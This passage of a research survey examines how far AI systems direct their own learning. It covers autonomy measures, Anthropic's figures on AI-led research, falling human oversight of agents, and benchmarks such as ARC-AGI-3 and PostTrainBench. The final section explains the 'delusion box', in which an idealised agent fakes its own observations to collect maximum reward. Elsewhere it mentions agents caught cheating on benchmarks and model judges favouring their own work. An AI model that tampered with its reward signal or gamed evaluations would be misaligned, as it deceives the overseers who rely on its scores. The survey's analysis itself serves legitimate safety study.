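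These experiments do not rule out acceleration. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its changes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and much stronger models might find better ones. AI companies' figures on how much research their models do would not settle the question either, because a model can do most of the research without getting faster at improving itself.

### What stays fixed

In each of the systems that researchers have built, people keep control of how to measure success.

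| System | What the system can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | All its software, including its measure of success | The rule that a new measure must be better by the current one |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and ways of working | The model's weights, the rule for picking agents, the coding benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Its tools, ways of working and method of making changes | The model's weights, the tasks and scoring, and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking agents |
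| SEAL | Its weights, through the data and settings it chooses | The training method and the questions that test each self-edit |
| AutoTrainess | The target model's weights | The agent's weights, the training software, the benchmark |
| RSI-Master | The target model's weights and the plan of research | The agent's weights, the permitted operations, the benchmark |
| RSI-Prime and RSI-Dojo | The target model's weights | The method by which researchers train the agent, the benchmark |

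A fixed benchmark makes progress easier to interpret, because if a system could rewrite its own test, a higher score might only mean that the test had become easier. But a fixed benchmark also limits which improvements a system can detect. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine would not favour an agent that wrote more readable code unless that code also passed more tests.

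## Measuring how much of its learning a system directs

Suppose one system can rewrite its own tools and another can choose its own training data. We can't tell from this alone which has more autonomy (how much of its learning it directs) or more ability (how well it learns when it directs itself).

Researchers have proposed many measures of autonomy. Most are based on how independently a system acts, so two equally independent agents would get the same score even if one had learned nothing.

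### Scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent "to operate without user involvement". It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In its example, the task is to study the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. A collaborator might analyse the data and leave the reading to the agent. A consultant comments on a plan that the agent writes and carries out. An approver does less than a consultant, and an observer does less than an approver.

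The model and its tools stay the same at every level, so the level depends on design rather than capability. The level also has little to do with learning. Feng and colleagues note that an agent with only a calculator could have high autonomy if it ran continuously in the background without supervision. Such an agent might not improve at arithmetic, however many sums it did.

Another way to grade an agent is to read its code, which is cheaper and safer than running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers inspected ten applications that use AutoGen, a popular framework for making agents. They graded what actions each application could take, where it ran, how its agents interacted, how it involved people, and how well a person could see what it was doing. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user after starting.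 The researchers' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on actions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One difficulty was that developers can add their own tools to those the framework provides.

Cihon and colleagues studied only whether a system can carry out decisions without human oversight, but their method could be useful for learning too. The code of a training run usually specifies where the data come from, what earns a reward and what determines the order of the tasks, so a reader can find many of the human choices there. But the code does not show what the system will choose once it is running.

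An observer who cannot see a system's code has to judge its autonomy from its behaviour. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes comparing the sequence of actions a system takes with the sequence a person would take, and counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. More edits mean a higher level of autonomy. The paper reports no experiment, and the measure would give odd results. A self-driving car that copied a human driver perfectly would score zero, which is the lowest level, while one that made the same turns in a senseless order would rank higher.

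Some indices include learning. Pittman describes one by Hrabia and colleagues (2015) that scores a system on six dimensions, one of which is learning, and combines the scores into a single number. A system can get a high combined score even if it doesn't learn at all. If all six dimensions counted equally, a system that scored zero on learning and full marks on everything else would get 0.83 out of 1.

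Measures that researchers classify under learning may also be about something else. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways to evaluate agents and includes a heading for "learning and adaptation", but many of the measures under it concern cost, planning and reliability. One is based on how many tokens an agent uses per completed task, and another is the rate at which it repeats actions without making progress. A model whose weights have not changed since its release could do very well on both.

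Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, use information theory instead of levels. Their first measure is

$$A = I(S_{t+1};\, S_t \mid E_t, E_{t-1}, \dots)$$

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and I is information in bits. The formula measures how much the system's present state helps predict its next one, given what the environment has done.

Suppose a learner practises either reading or arithmetic each day. If it does whatever its teacher says, its autonomy is 0 bits, because anyone who knows the teacher's instructions can predict its choice without looking at the learner. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its autonomy is also 0 bits, because yesterday's choice doesn't help predict today's. If it picks the first subject at random and then strictly alternates, its autonomy is 1 bit.

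The measure rightly excludes behavior that comes from obedience or chance. But a system that follows a rigid timetable gets the maximum score, even if a person wrote the timetable. The score also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the timetable hangs on the classroom wall, it belongs to the environment, and a learner that follows it scores 0 bits. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that separating system from environment is less straightforward than it seems. They also warn that this measure works well only when the system cannot influence its environment. A learner that picks its own data does influence what it sees next. For such cases they propose a causal version, which requires knowing how the system and environment affect each other.

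### An audit of the four choices

A more direct approach is to examine the four choices that shape any learning process: the data, the goals or tasks, the measure of success and the learning procedure. For each choice, an evaluator can ask who made it, when, and whether the system could have chosen differently.

These questions separate cases that would get the same rating on a scale of user involvement. SLAI T-Rex's three-stage schedule and Actor-Curator can both run without intervention, so a person could be just an observer of either. But people fixed SLAI T-Rex's schedule before training began, while Actor-Curator keeps adapting its selection of problems as the model learns.

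The timing of a choice matters because what a system learns cannot affect choices people have already made. People who choose during development can at least respond to the system, as the Olmo 3 team did when it compared candidate versions of its model.

To test whether a system could have chosen otherwise, one would repeat the run with the same instructions, code and random numbers, and change only what the system has learned. If the choice changes, it depended on what the system had learned. A fixed schedule fails this test. So does a robot arm that picks its targets at random, because the same random numbers produce the same targets. Olmo 3's filter passes, since a model that succeeded on different prompts would have kept different ones. But the filter could only keep or drop prompts that people had collected, so the audit should also record how wide a range of options the system had.

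The table applies the audit to four systems. Each entry shows who made the choice, when they made it, and whether the system could have chosen otherwise. A PostTrainBench agent has a few hours to improve a small language model, and an ARC-AGI-3 player gets unfamiliar games without instructions.

| Choice | Conventionally trained language model | Absolute Zero Reasoner | PostTrainBench agent and the model it trains | ARC-AGI-3 player |
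|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | People, before training. No | The model, during training. Yes, within valid Python programs | The agent, during its run. Yes | The player, at every action. Yes, within the game |
| Goals or tasks | People, before training. No | People chose three types of problem beforehand; the model writes each problem. Yes, within those types | People, beforehand. No | The designers, beforehand. No, though the player has to work out what the goal is |
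| Measure of success | People, before training. No | People, before training. No | People, beforehand. No, although the agent can decide what to reward along the way | The designers, beforehand. No |
| Learning procedure | People, before training and between its stages. No | People, before training. No | The agent, during its run. Yes | People, beforehand, for the weights; the player, during the game, for how it tests its ideas. In part |

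None of these systems chooses the final measure of its success. Counting the yeses would hide differences between systems, because the Absolute Zero Reasoner and the PostTrainBench agent have two each but control very different parts of their learning. The Absolute Zero Reasoner writes its own problems but cannot change the procedure that trains it on them, while the PostTrainBench agent designs a training procedure for a task it cannot change.

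The PostTrainBench column also depends on treating the agent and the small model as one system. The small model makes no choices about its own training. The agent makes many of them, but its own weights do not change, so on its own it only teaches.

Most entries follow from how the systems work, but a "yes" should ideally be backed by an experiment. The tests of SPICE, which writes its questions from documents, come close to this. The same early solver did worse on questions from later versions of the proposer, so the proposer's learning had changed the questions it wrote.

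### Figures from inside AI companies

Most of the published data on how much AI systems decide in practice come from Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main measure is turn length, "how much time has elapsed between when Claude starts working and when it stops". Claude may stop because it has finished, it has a question or the user interrupts.

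Claude's median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. Turn length also doesn't measure what Claude decided during a turn, or whether anything it found out will help in the next session.

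For the same study, Claude rated the autonomy of agents' individual actions from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, so an agent can evidently score high on such a scale for a job with almost nothing to learn.

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is closer to the audit, because it measures who makes the decisions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and Claude made the rest. These decisions concern the user's project, so they bear on learning only when that project is to train a model.

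Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

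Anthropic acknowledges that a model can more easily beat people at moments when they went wrong. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a third of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model with these two success rates would win about 35% of the time overall. This figure could be too low, because a model that suggested the same strong move as the researcher might not count as having won. It could also be too high, because the judge knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

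The test is therefore better evidence that models are improving than of how they compare with researchers. Each model faced the same 129 moments, but with so few, each percentage could be off by about 8 points. The test covers only the choice of what to try next, after the researcher had already decided what to investigate.

Anthropic also describes a project from April 2026 in which agents made many more of the choices. They looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so in the audit's terms they chose the procedure. People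 chose the goal and the measure of success by selecting the problem and writing the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so freedom to design the experiments did not ensure a generally useful method.

### What it means to lead 26% of research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a company-wide measure of "how much of AI R&D is performed by AI itself". By this measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

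The figure builds on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which listed over sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated how far current systems automate each one. According to Envisioning, a website, the scale runs from 0, for tasks to which AI contributes nothing, to 5, for tasks that AI completes with almost no human help, and tasks that AI leads are one step below the top.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned levels of AI autonomy. Claude led under 1% of the work in February. By August, AI was at least collaborating on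 over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The definition leaves out who writes the high-level prompt. Someone who tells Claude to find out why a model is bad at geometry has chosen the learning target, even if Claude does everything else. If choosing targets made up 5% of the work, Claude's share could rise to 95% while people still chose every target. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still had large gaps.

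The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret. A task counts as led by AI only once it crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement can move many tasks across at once if they were just below it. The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months is good evidence that Claude took on a larger share of the work, but it does not mean that Claude became 26 times better at research.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is a problem for any system that has to judge its own success. It also casts some doubt on Anthropic's measures, because Claude judged the test of next steps and assigned the levels behind the 26%. The bias can't have been overwhelming in the test of next steps, because the same kind of judge seldom preferred the model's suggestion when the researcher had made a strong move. No comparable check is available for the 26%, but people could provide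 one by grading a sample of the same tasks.

### When people stop checking

Many measures of autonomy go up when people intervene less. Pittman cites a formula by Meakin (2021) that makes this explicit:

$$\text{independence} \propto \frac{N_{\text{changes}} - N_{\text{interventions}}}{N_{\text{changes}}}$$

A robot that changes something in its surroundings 100 times while its supervisor steps in 5 times scores 0.95. If the supervisor never steps in, the robot scores 1, even if it drops everything it picks up.

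The same ambiguity affects data from real use. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If a session contains nine moments at which an attentive person would step in, and the user notices 60% of them, the user intervenes 5.4 times on average. That average falls to 3.3 if Claude improves until only 5.5 such moments remain, or if Claude stays the same and the user notices only 37% of the nine.

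Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that at least part of the fall came from improvement. But Claude judged which sessions were successful.

Some evidence also suggests that users were still paying attention. Among users in general, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

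Watching has become harder since then. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Software now does most of the checking. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

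A change in a product's settings can also reduce the number of human approvals, even if the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several of its plans in August 2026, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Asking employees how much the AI contributes does not avoid the problem. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

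Better measures would record human attention as well as intervention. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes, among other metrics, tracking how researchers divide their time, which could show whether they still spend any of it on checking. A company could also have reviewers read a random sample of sessions in full, however closely the original user had watched, and count the moments when someone should have stepped in. If they found nine such moments per session in both August and December, users would have become less attentive and Claude would not have improved.

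## Tests that score learning without instructions

A system can make many decisions about its own learning and still make them badly. Several tests from 2026 leave such decisions to the system and score the result. In ARC-AGI-3, the system has to work out how to play an unfamiliar game. In PostTrainBench, it has to train a small language model by any method it chooses. Curation-Bench and AutoDataBench test only how well the system picks or writes training data for another model.

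### A game without rules

An ARC-AGI-3 game uses a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes between moves. No text explains what the keys do or how to win.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the rules of one game, BP35. The left key moves the player's piece one cell left if that cell is free. Clicking a green support removes it. When gravity points upwards, the piece rises if the cell above it is clear. A new player has to discover these rules by trying things. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

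The designers tried to make sure that neither luck nor general knowledge would be enough to solve the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the games contain no numbers, letters or recognizable pictures, and random play should solve any level beyond the introductory ones no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The games used for official scores are not public.

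Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten solved completely. When the Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, though a typical person might fail several.

### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the number of actions a system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

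$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, the ratio is 0.5, and squaring it lowers the score to 0.25. A system that takes 20 actions scores 1, and one that takes 100 scores 0.04. The cap of 1.15 stops a shortcut on one level from distorting the average.

At launch, the baseline was the action count of the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14 the baseline became the median person's count and the cap rose from 1 to 1.15. One reason for the new baseline, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, is that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. If the second-best person took 15 actions and the median person 20, a system that took 40 would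 score 0.14 under the old rule and 0.25 under the new one.

The official baseline for a level is now the upper median of the number of actions taken by people who completed it. If four people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest number. It therefore describes a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than a typical player.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

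Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason between moves for as long as its budget allows. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computation it uses. Experience is the quantity that matters in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. If all the games had five levels, a system that matched the human baseline on the first level of every game and then stopped would have scored 6.7%. The models therefore rarely completed even the introductory levels efficiently.

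Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than most people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores under two set-ups and at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
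| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the adapted run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The designers found that once a strong model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, they had expected even a model that solved a game to need much more exploration than a person.

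### Why the set-up matters

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations so that they still fit in its context window.

Astra's results suggest that it lost most of its marks because of problems with memory. It scored almost 97% with the adapted set-up, even with reasoning effort set to none. With the standard set-up, its score depended heavily on reasoning effort, probably because it had to work out again what its notes had left out.

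ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it treats all companies' models alike, and because a future general AI should be able to cope with it. But the people who set the baseline kept their memories between moves, so the adapted set-up is the fairer comparison with them. The standard score is still informative about self-directed learning, because a learner has to choose what to remember. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%.

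Other set-ups help by adding human ideas about how to play. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87, which was not one of those three, but stayed at 0% on BP35. Such a score partly measures how well the researchers' strategy suits the game, and the Foundation keeps these results off its official leaderboard. Memory that any conversation could use differs from these set-ups because it contains no hints about how to play.

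A model might also have practised on similar games before the test. The Foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, which used numbers to represent colours, because a Gemini 3 model named the right colours in its reasoning without being told which number stood for which. In Chollet's terms, knowledge from such practice would count as priors, so a high score would reflect less learning during the test. The designers deliberately made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but can't rule out all benefit.

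The records of Astra's play show a good deal of learning within a game. It wrote down rules, positions and plans in a compact shorthand it invented while playing. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it started a game called TU93 by writing a program to navigate a maze. It then wrote others for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The people in the baseline had no such tools, so their results are not comparable with those from this set-up.

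### Working out a goal and setting one

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the test came out, calls the skill of finding out how to win "goal acquisition". The Foundation's later report calls it goal-setting and describes it as finding "interesting or desirable future states", guided partly by the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The earlier name fits better because the test's designers decide what counts as winning.

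An experiment could separate the skill of inferring a game's goal from the skill of setting one's own. Designers could make two versions of a game with the same rules, one that ends when the player reaches a door and one that ends when all the blocks are red. A player that infers goals well should end up walking to the door in the first version and painting blocks in the second. A player that sets its own goals might build a wall in both, and the game gives us no way to judge that choice.

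Inferring a goal can depend heavily on knowing how games usually work. Liu and colleagues asked 64 people to think aloud as they played, and collected 144 successful games. In TU93, one player identified the green endpoint as the goal before the 14th action but reached it only after the 23rd. Of the rules they came across, people correctly described 4.0% before seeing them operate. Models in five set-ups built to help them did so for between 7.3% and 11.3%. The models may have known more games, or they may have recorded more of their guesses.

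Both groups also drew on familiar games and corrected themselves. A person playing BP35 thought one object was a teleport pipe like those in Super Mario, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. Both groups commonly tested specific ideas, but people more often explored without a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues recommend that future tests include rules that contradict what players expect from other games, so that players have to learn more and guess less.

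Players of ARC-AGI-3 set some of their own goals as they play, such as finding out what a key does by pressing it. Choosing well what to learn next saves actions, so the test rewards good choices, as long as they help the player win the designers' game.

### Training a model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent more to decide. The agent gets a base model, one test on which to improve that model, internet access, one graphics processor and ten hours, but no training data, starting code or recommended settings. Each agent faces 28 combinations of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests. It may not train on the test questions, change the scoring or substitute another model. If an automatic judge detects cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score, which happened in several agents' runs.

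In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model that initially scored zero at writing short programs. Claude collected about 203,000 examples, but training timed out after almost six hours, with only 38% of the planned steps completed. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and the model scored 28.7%. With under an hour left, Claude trained the model again on 30,000 examples, and it scored 37.3%.

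The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The table also shows the untrained models' scores when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
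| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of the improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. An untrained model often knows more than its score reflects, and a few examples in the prompt can bring out some of that knowledge. The agent's training beat this kind of prompting by a weighted average of 5.1 points. Function calling, which means writing the exact command that operates a software tool, contributed about 5.5 points to that average. On the other six tests combined, the training did slightly worse than the prompting.

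Agents beat the official models in three narrow cases. They got one model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and another to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. The agents could train for one test at the expense of everything else, while the developers had to make their models useful for many purposes. The third case, 33% against 31% in science, is weak evidence because the lead amounts to about nine of the test's 448 questions, and random guessing would score 25%.

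The agents could use any training method, but every agent relied mainly on having the model imitate worked answers. Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. Most agents focused on adjusting data and settings, and many stopped long before the ten hours were up. Rank and colleagues expect that matching the official models will probably take more advanced methods, such as reinforcement learning or imitation of stronger models.

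The program the agent worked through also affected the results, as in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding program and 7.7% in an open-source one.

Scores have risen since. The RSI-Master system described earlier reached 54.5 with Kimi K3, but on a version of the test with only one base model. This average isn't directly comparable to the official models' 51.1%, so agents may not have overtaken them.

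### Choosing only the data

When an agent does badly on PostTrainBench, the cause might be poor data, a poor method or a missing file. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the choice of data with Curation-Bench. In its main version, the agent picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trains the model and reports its scores on eight tests. The agent can then revise its selection, ten times in all.

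Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, raised the model's score from 28.8 to 33.7 on average. Training on the entire pool gave 37.1, so the agent achieved 59% of the possible gain with 1.5% of the data. But 10,000 random examples already gave 31.9 on average, or 37% of the gain, so the agent's judgement was responsible for the difference between 31.9 and 33.7.

Even that comparison favors the agent, because it could make ten attempts and keep the best. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, 1.2 points below the agent. The agent's feedback also came from the same eight tests that determined its final score, so some of its advantage might disappear on new questions. It still did slightly better than two published methods that people had designed for the task, which scored 33.2 and 33.3.

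The agents were better at running experiments than at thinking of them. In one session, Claude Code began by balancing the sources of the images and spent most of the remaining attempts adjusting the proportions. When given a list of other strategies, it tried new kinds of selection more often (43% of attempts, up from 27%), but its best result did not improve.

The agent did better when the researchers required it to adapt a published method at every attempt. One session then reached 34.9, more than either of the two published methods achieved with ten times as much data. In that session, the agent chose examples that were difficult for the model but discarded the most difficult ones, which were likely to contain errors. The average over all sessions with this requirement was only 34.0, so it did not reliably produce such a high score. Another strict requirement, to justify each attempt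 with evidence from earlier ones, lowered the average to 32.9.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, ask agents to write data instead of selecting it. The agent sees a task, such as reconciling budgets across departments, and the records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It then has 45 minutes to write one new task that would be useful for training that model. The score is

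$$\text{score} = \text{validity} \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{quality}$$

Validity is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers or a problem that only changes the names in the original. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 if not. The original records show the target model's weak points and other notable behaviours, and quality depends on how many of these the new task brings out. If there are five, bringing out three is enough for full marks on quality. A task that the model solves every time scores zero overall, even if it brings out all five.

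Difficulty was the main obstacle, as most of the five agents' tasks were too hard or too easy for the model. Depending on the agent, 14.6% to 25.0% of tasks had suitable difficulty, and no agent had an overall score above 0.20. The agents could recognize what the model needed to practise, and their valid tasks of suitable difficulty were high quality, scoring from 0.70 to 0.97.

Six attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. A task that the model solves half the time in the long run would fail the check 12.5% of the time by chance, and one that it solves 90% of the time would pass about 11% of the time. Chance alone can't explain why four out of five tasks failed, but it makes small differences between agents unreliable, especially since each agent wrote only 48 tasks.

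Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had three hours instead of 45 minutes. The work takes time because an agent can find out how hard a task is only by having the target model try it, and then has to adjust the task and test it again. The extra time produced more usable tasks, but each still cost about $12.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also took the test by writing tasks for itself. It got the difficulty right in 12 of its 48 tasks, more than any other agent, but seven of those were invalid. Its new tasks were often the original problem with superficial changes. An accurate estimate of its own abilities may have helped, but copying a task of known difficulty would produce the same pattern.

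Luo and colleagues did not train the target model on any of the new tasks. AutoDataBench therefore shows whether a task meets the standards a data team would apply, but not whether practising it improves the model. Curation-Bench measures that improvement, but its main version only tests choosing among existing examples.

### Testing the parts and the whole

Dupoux and colleagues propose two kinds of test for machines that direct their own learning. One kind, unit tests, would examine one ability at a time. A test of learning by observation could measure how few examples a system needs before it recognizes new ones. A test of learning by action could measure how quickly the system adapts to a new task with few rewards. A test of the controller that chooses between these two ways of learning could measure how efficiently the system switches when conditions change.

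None of the four tests above isolates the ability to switch between ways of learning. A test could do this by giving a learner a machine it can master by watching a demonstrator, then secretly changing the machine so that the demonstrator's method fails. A good controller would detect that its predictions had got worse and start experimenting, while a poor one would keep watching. PostTrainBench lets agents make a similar switch, from imitation to reinforcement learning, but it scores only the final model, so it can't show whether an agent switched at the right time.

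Integration tests would compare complete systems with people. Besides the comparison on new video games mentioned earlier, Dupoux and colleagues suggest measuring how many hours of exposure a system needs to learn a language as well as a child does. Current language models would do very badly on this test. A person who heard 100,000 words a day for 80 years would hear about 3 billion, while Olmo 3 trained on trillions of tokens.

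### The worth of a self-chosen target

In all these tests, people set the target. They decide what wins a game, which test a small model should do well on, and what makes a training task good. Luo and colleagues point out that their agents did not have to invent a subject or decide what a good task was. A system that ignored its target and learned something more valuable would get a low score. No established test yet scores whether a target the system chose itself was worth learning.

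A test could measure part of this by comparing different ways of choosing what to practise. Suppose three copies of a system each spend 30 hours in a new environment. One picks its own targets, one gets random targets, and one gets targets from an experienced teacher. All three then attempt ten tasks that nobody had told them about. If they complete six, four and seven respectively, the system's own choices led to two more completed tasks than random targets and one fewer than the teacher's. The island experiment by Cloos and colleagues included the free practice and the later tasks, but not the comparisons with random and teacher-chosen targets.

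The result would depend on the ten tasks. A copy that spent its time learning to throw would seem to have chosen well if most of the tasks involved reaching high places, and badly if most involved drawing. A wider range of tasks would reduce this problem, but somebody still has to choose the range and might not think to include the most valuable thing a system could learn.

An evaluator could instead count how often people or other systems later use what the system learned. This would give credit for discoveries that nobody had thought to include in a list of tasks, but it could take years and would favour targets that were already popular. ARC Prize is looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation in its next tests, since every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a fixed goal.

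## Risks when a system sets its own training objective

A system that set its own training objective, unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, could choose one that is easy to satisfy, or keep a sensible one and tamper with the evidence of its performance. Theorists analysed both possibilities for idealised agents long before language models began writing their own training problems.

### An agent that controls its own inputs

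Ring and Orseau introduced the "delusion box" in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box sits between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program, d, to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives only the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o_t^{e})$$

Here oᵉ is the observation from the environment and o is the observation the agent receives. A heating system with such a box could keep the house at 20 degrees, or it could set the box to report 20 degrees whatever the actual temperature.

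Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The reinforcement-learning agent would have the box report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

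$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one.

The goal-seeking agent's objective is to observe that it has reached a certain goal, and success loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and using the box to fake the observations takes four, the agent will use the box even if it assigns only a 2% probability to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent would have the box show something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

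Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes it as a completely autonomous agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. It learns by ruling out possible explanations of what it observes. A row of zeros that it wrote itself rules out no explanations of the world behind the box, so the agent learns more by observing that world directly.

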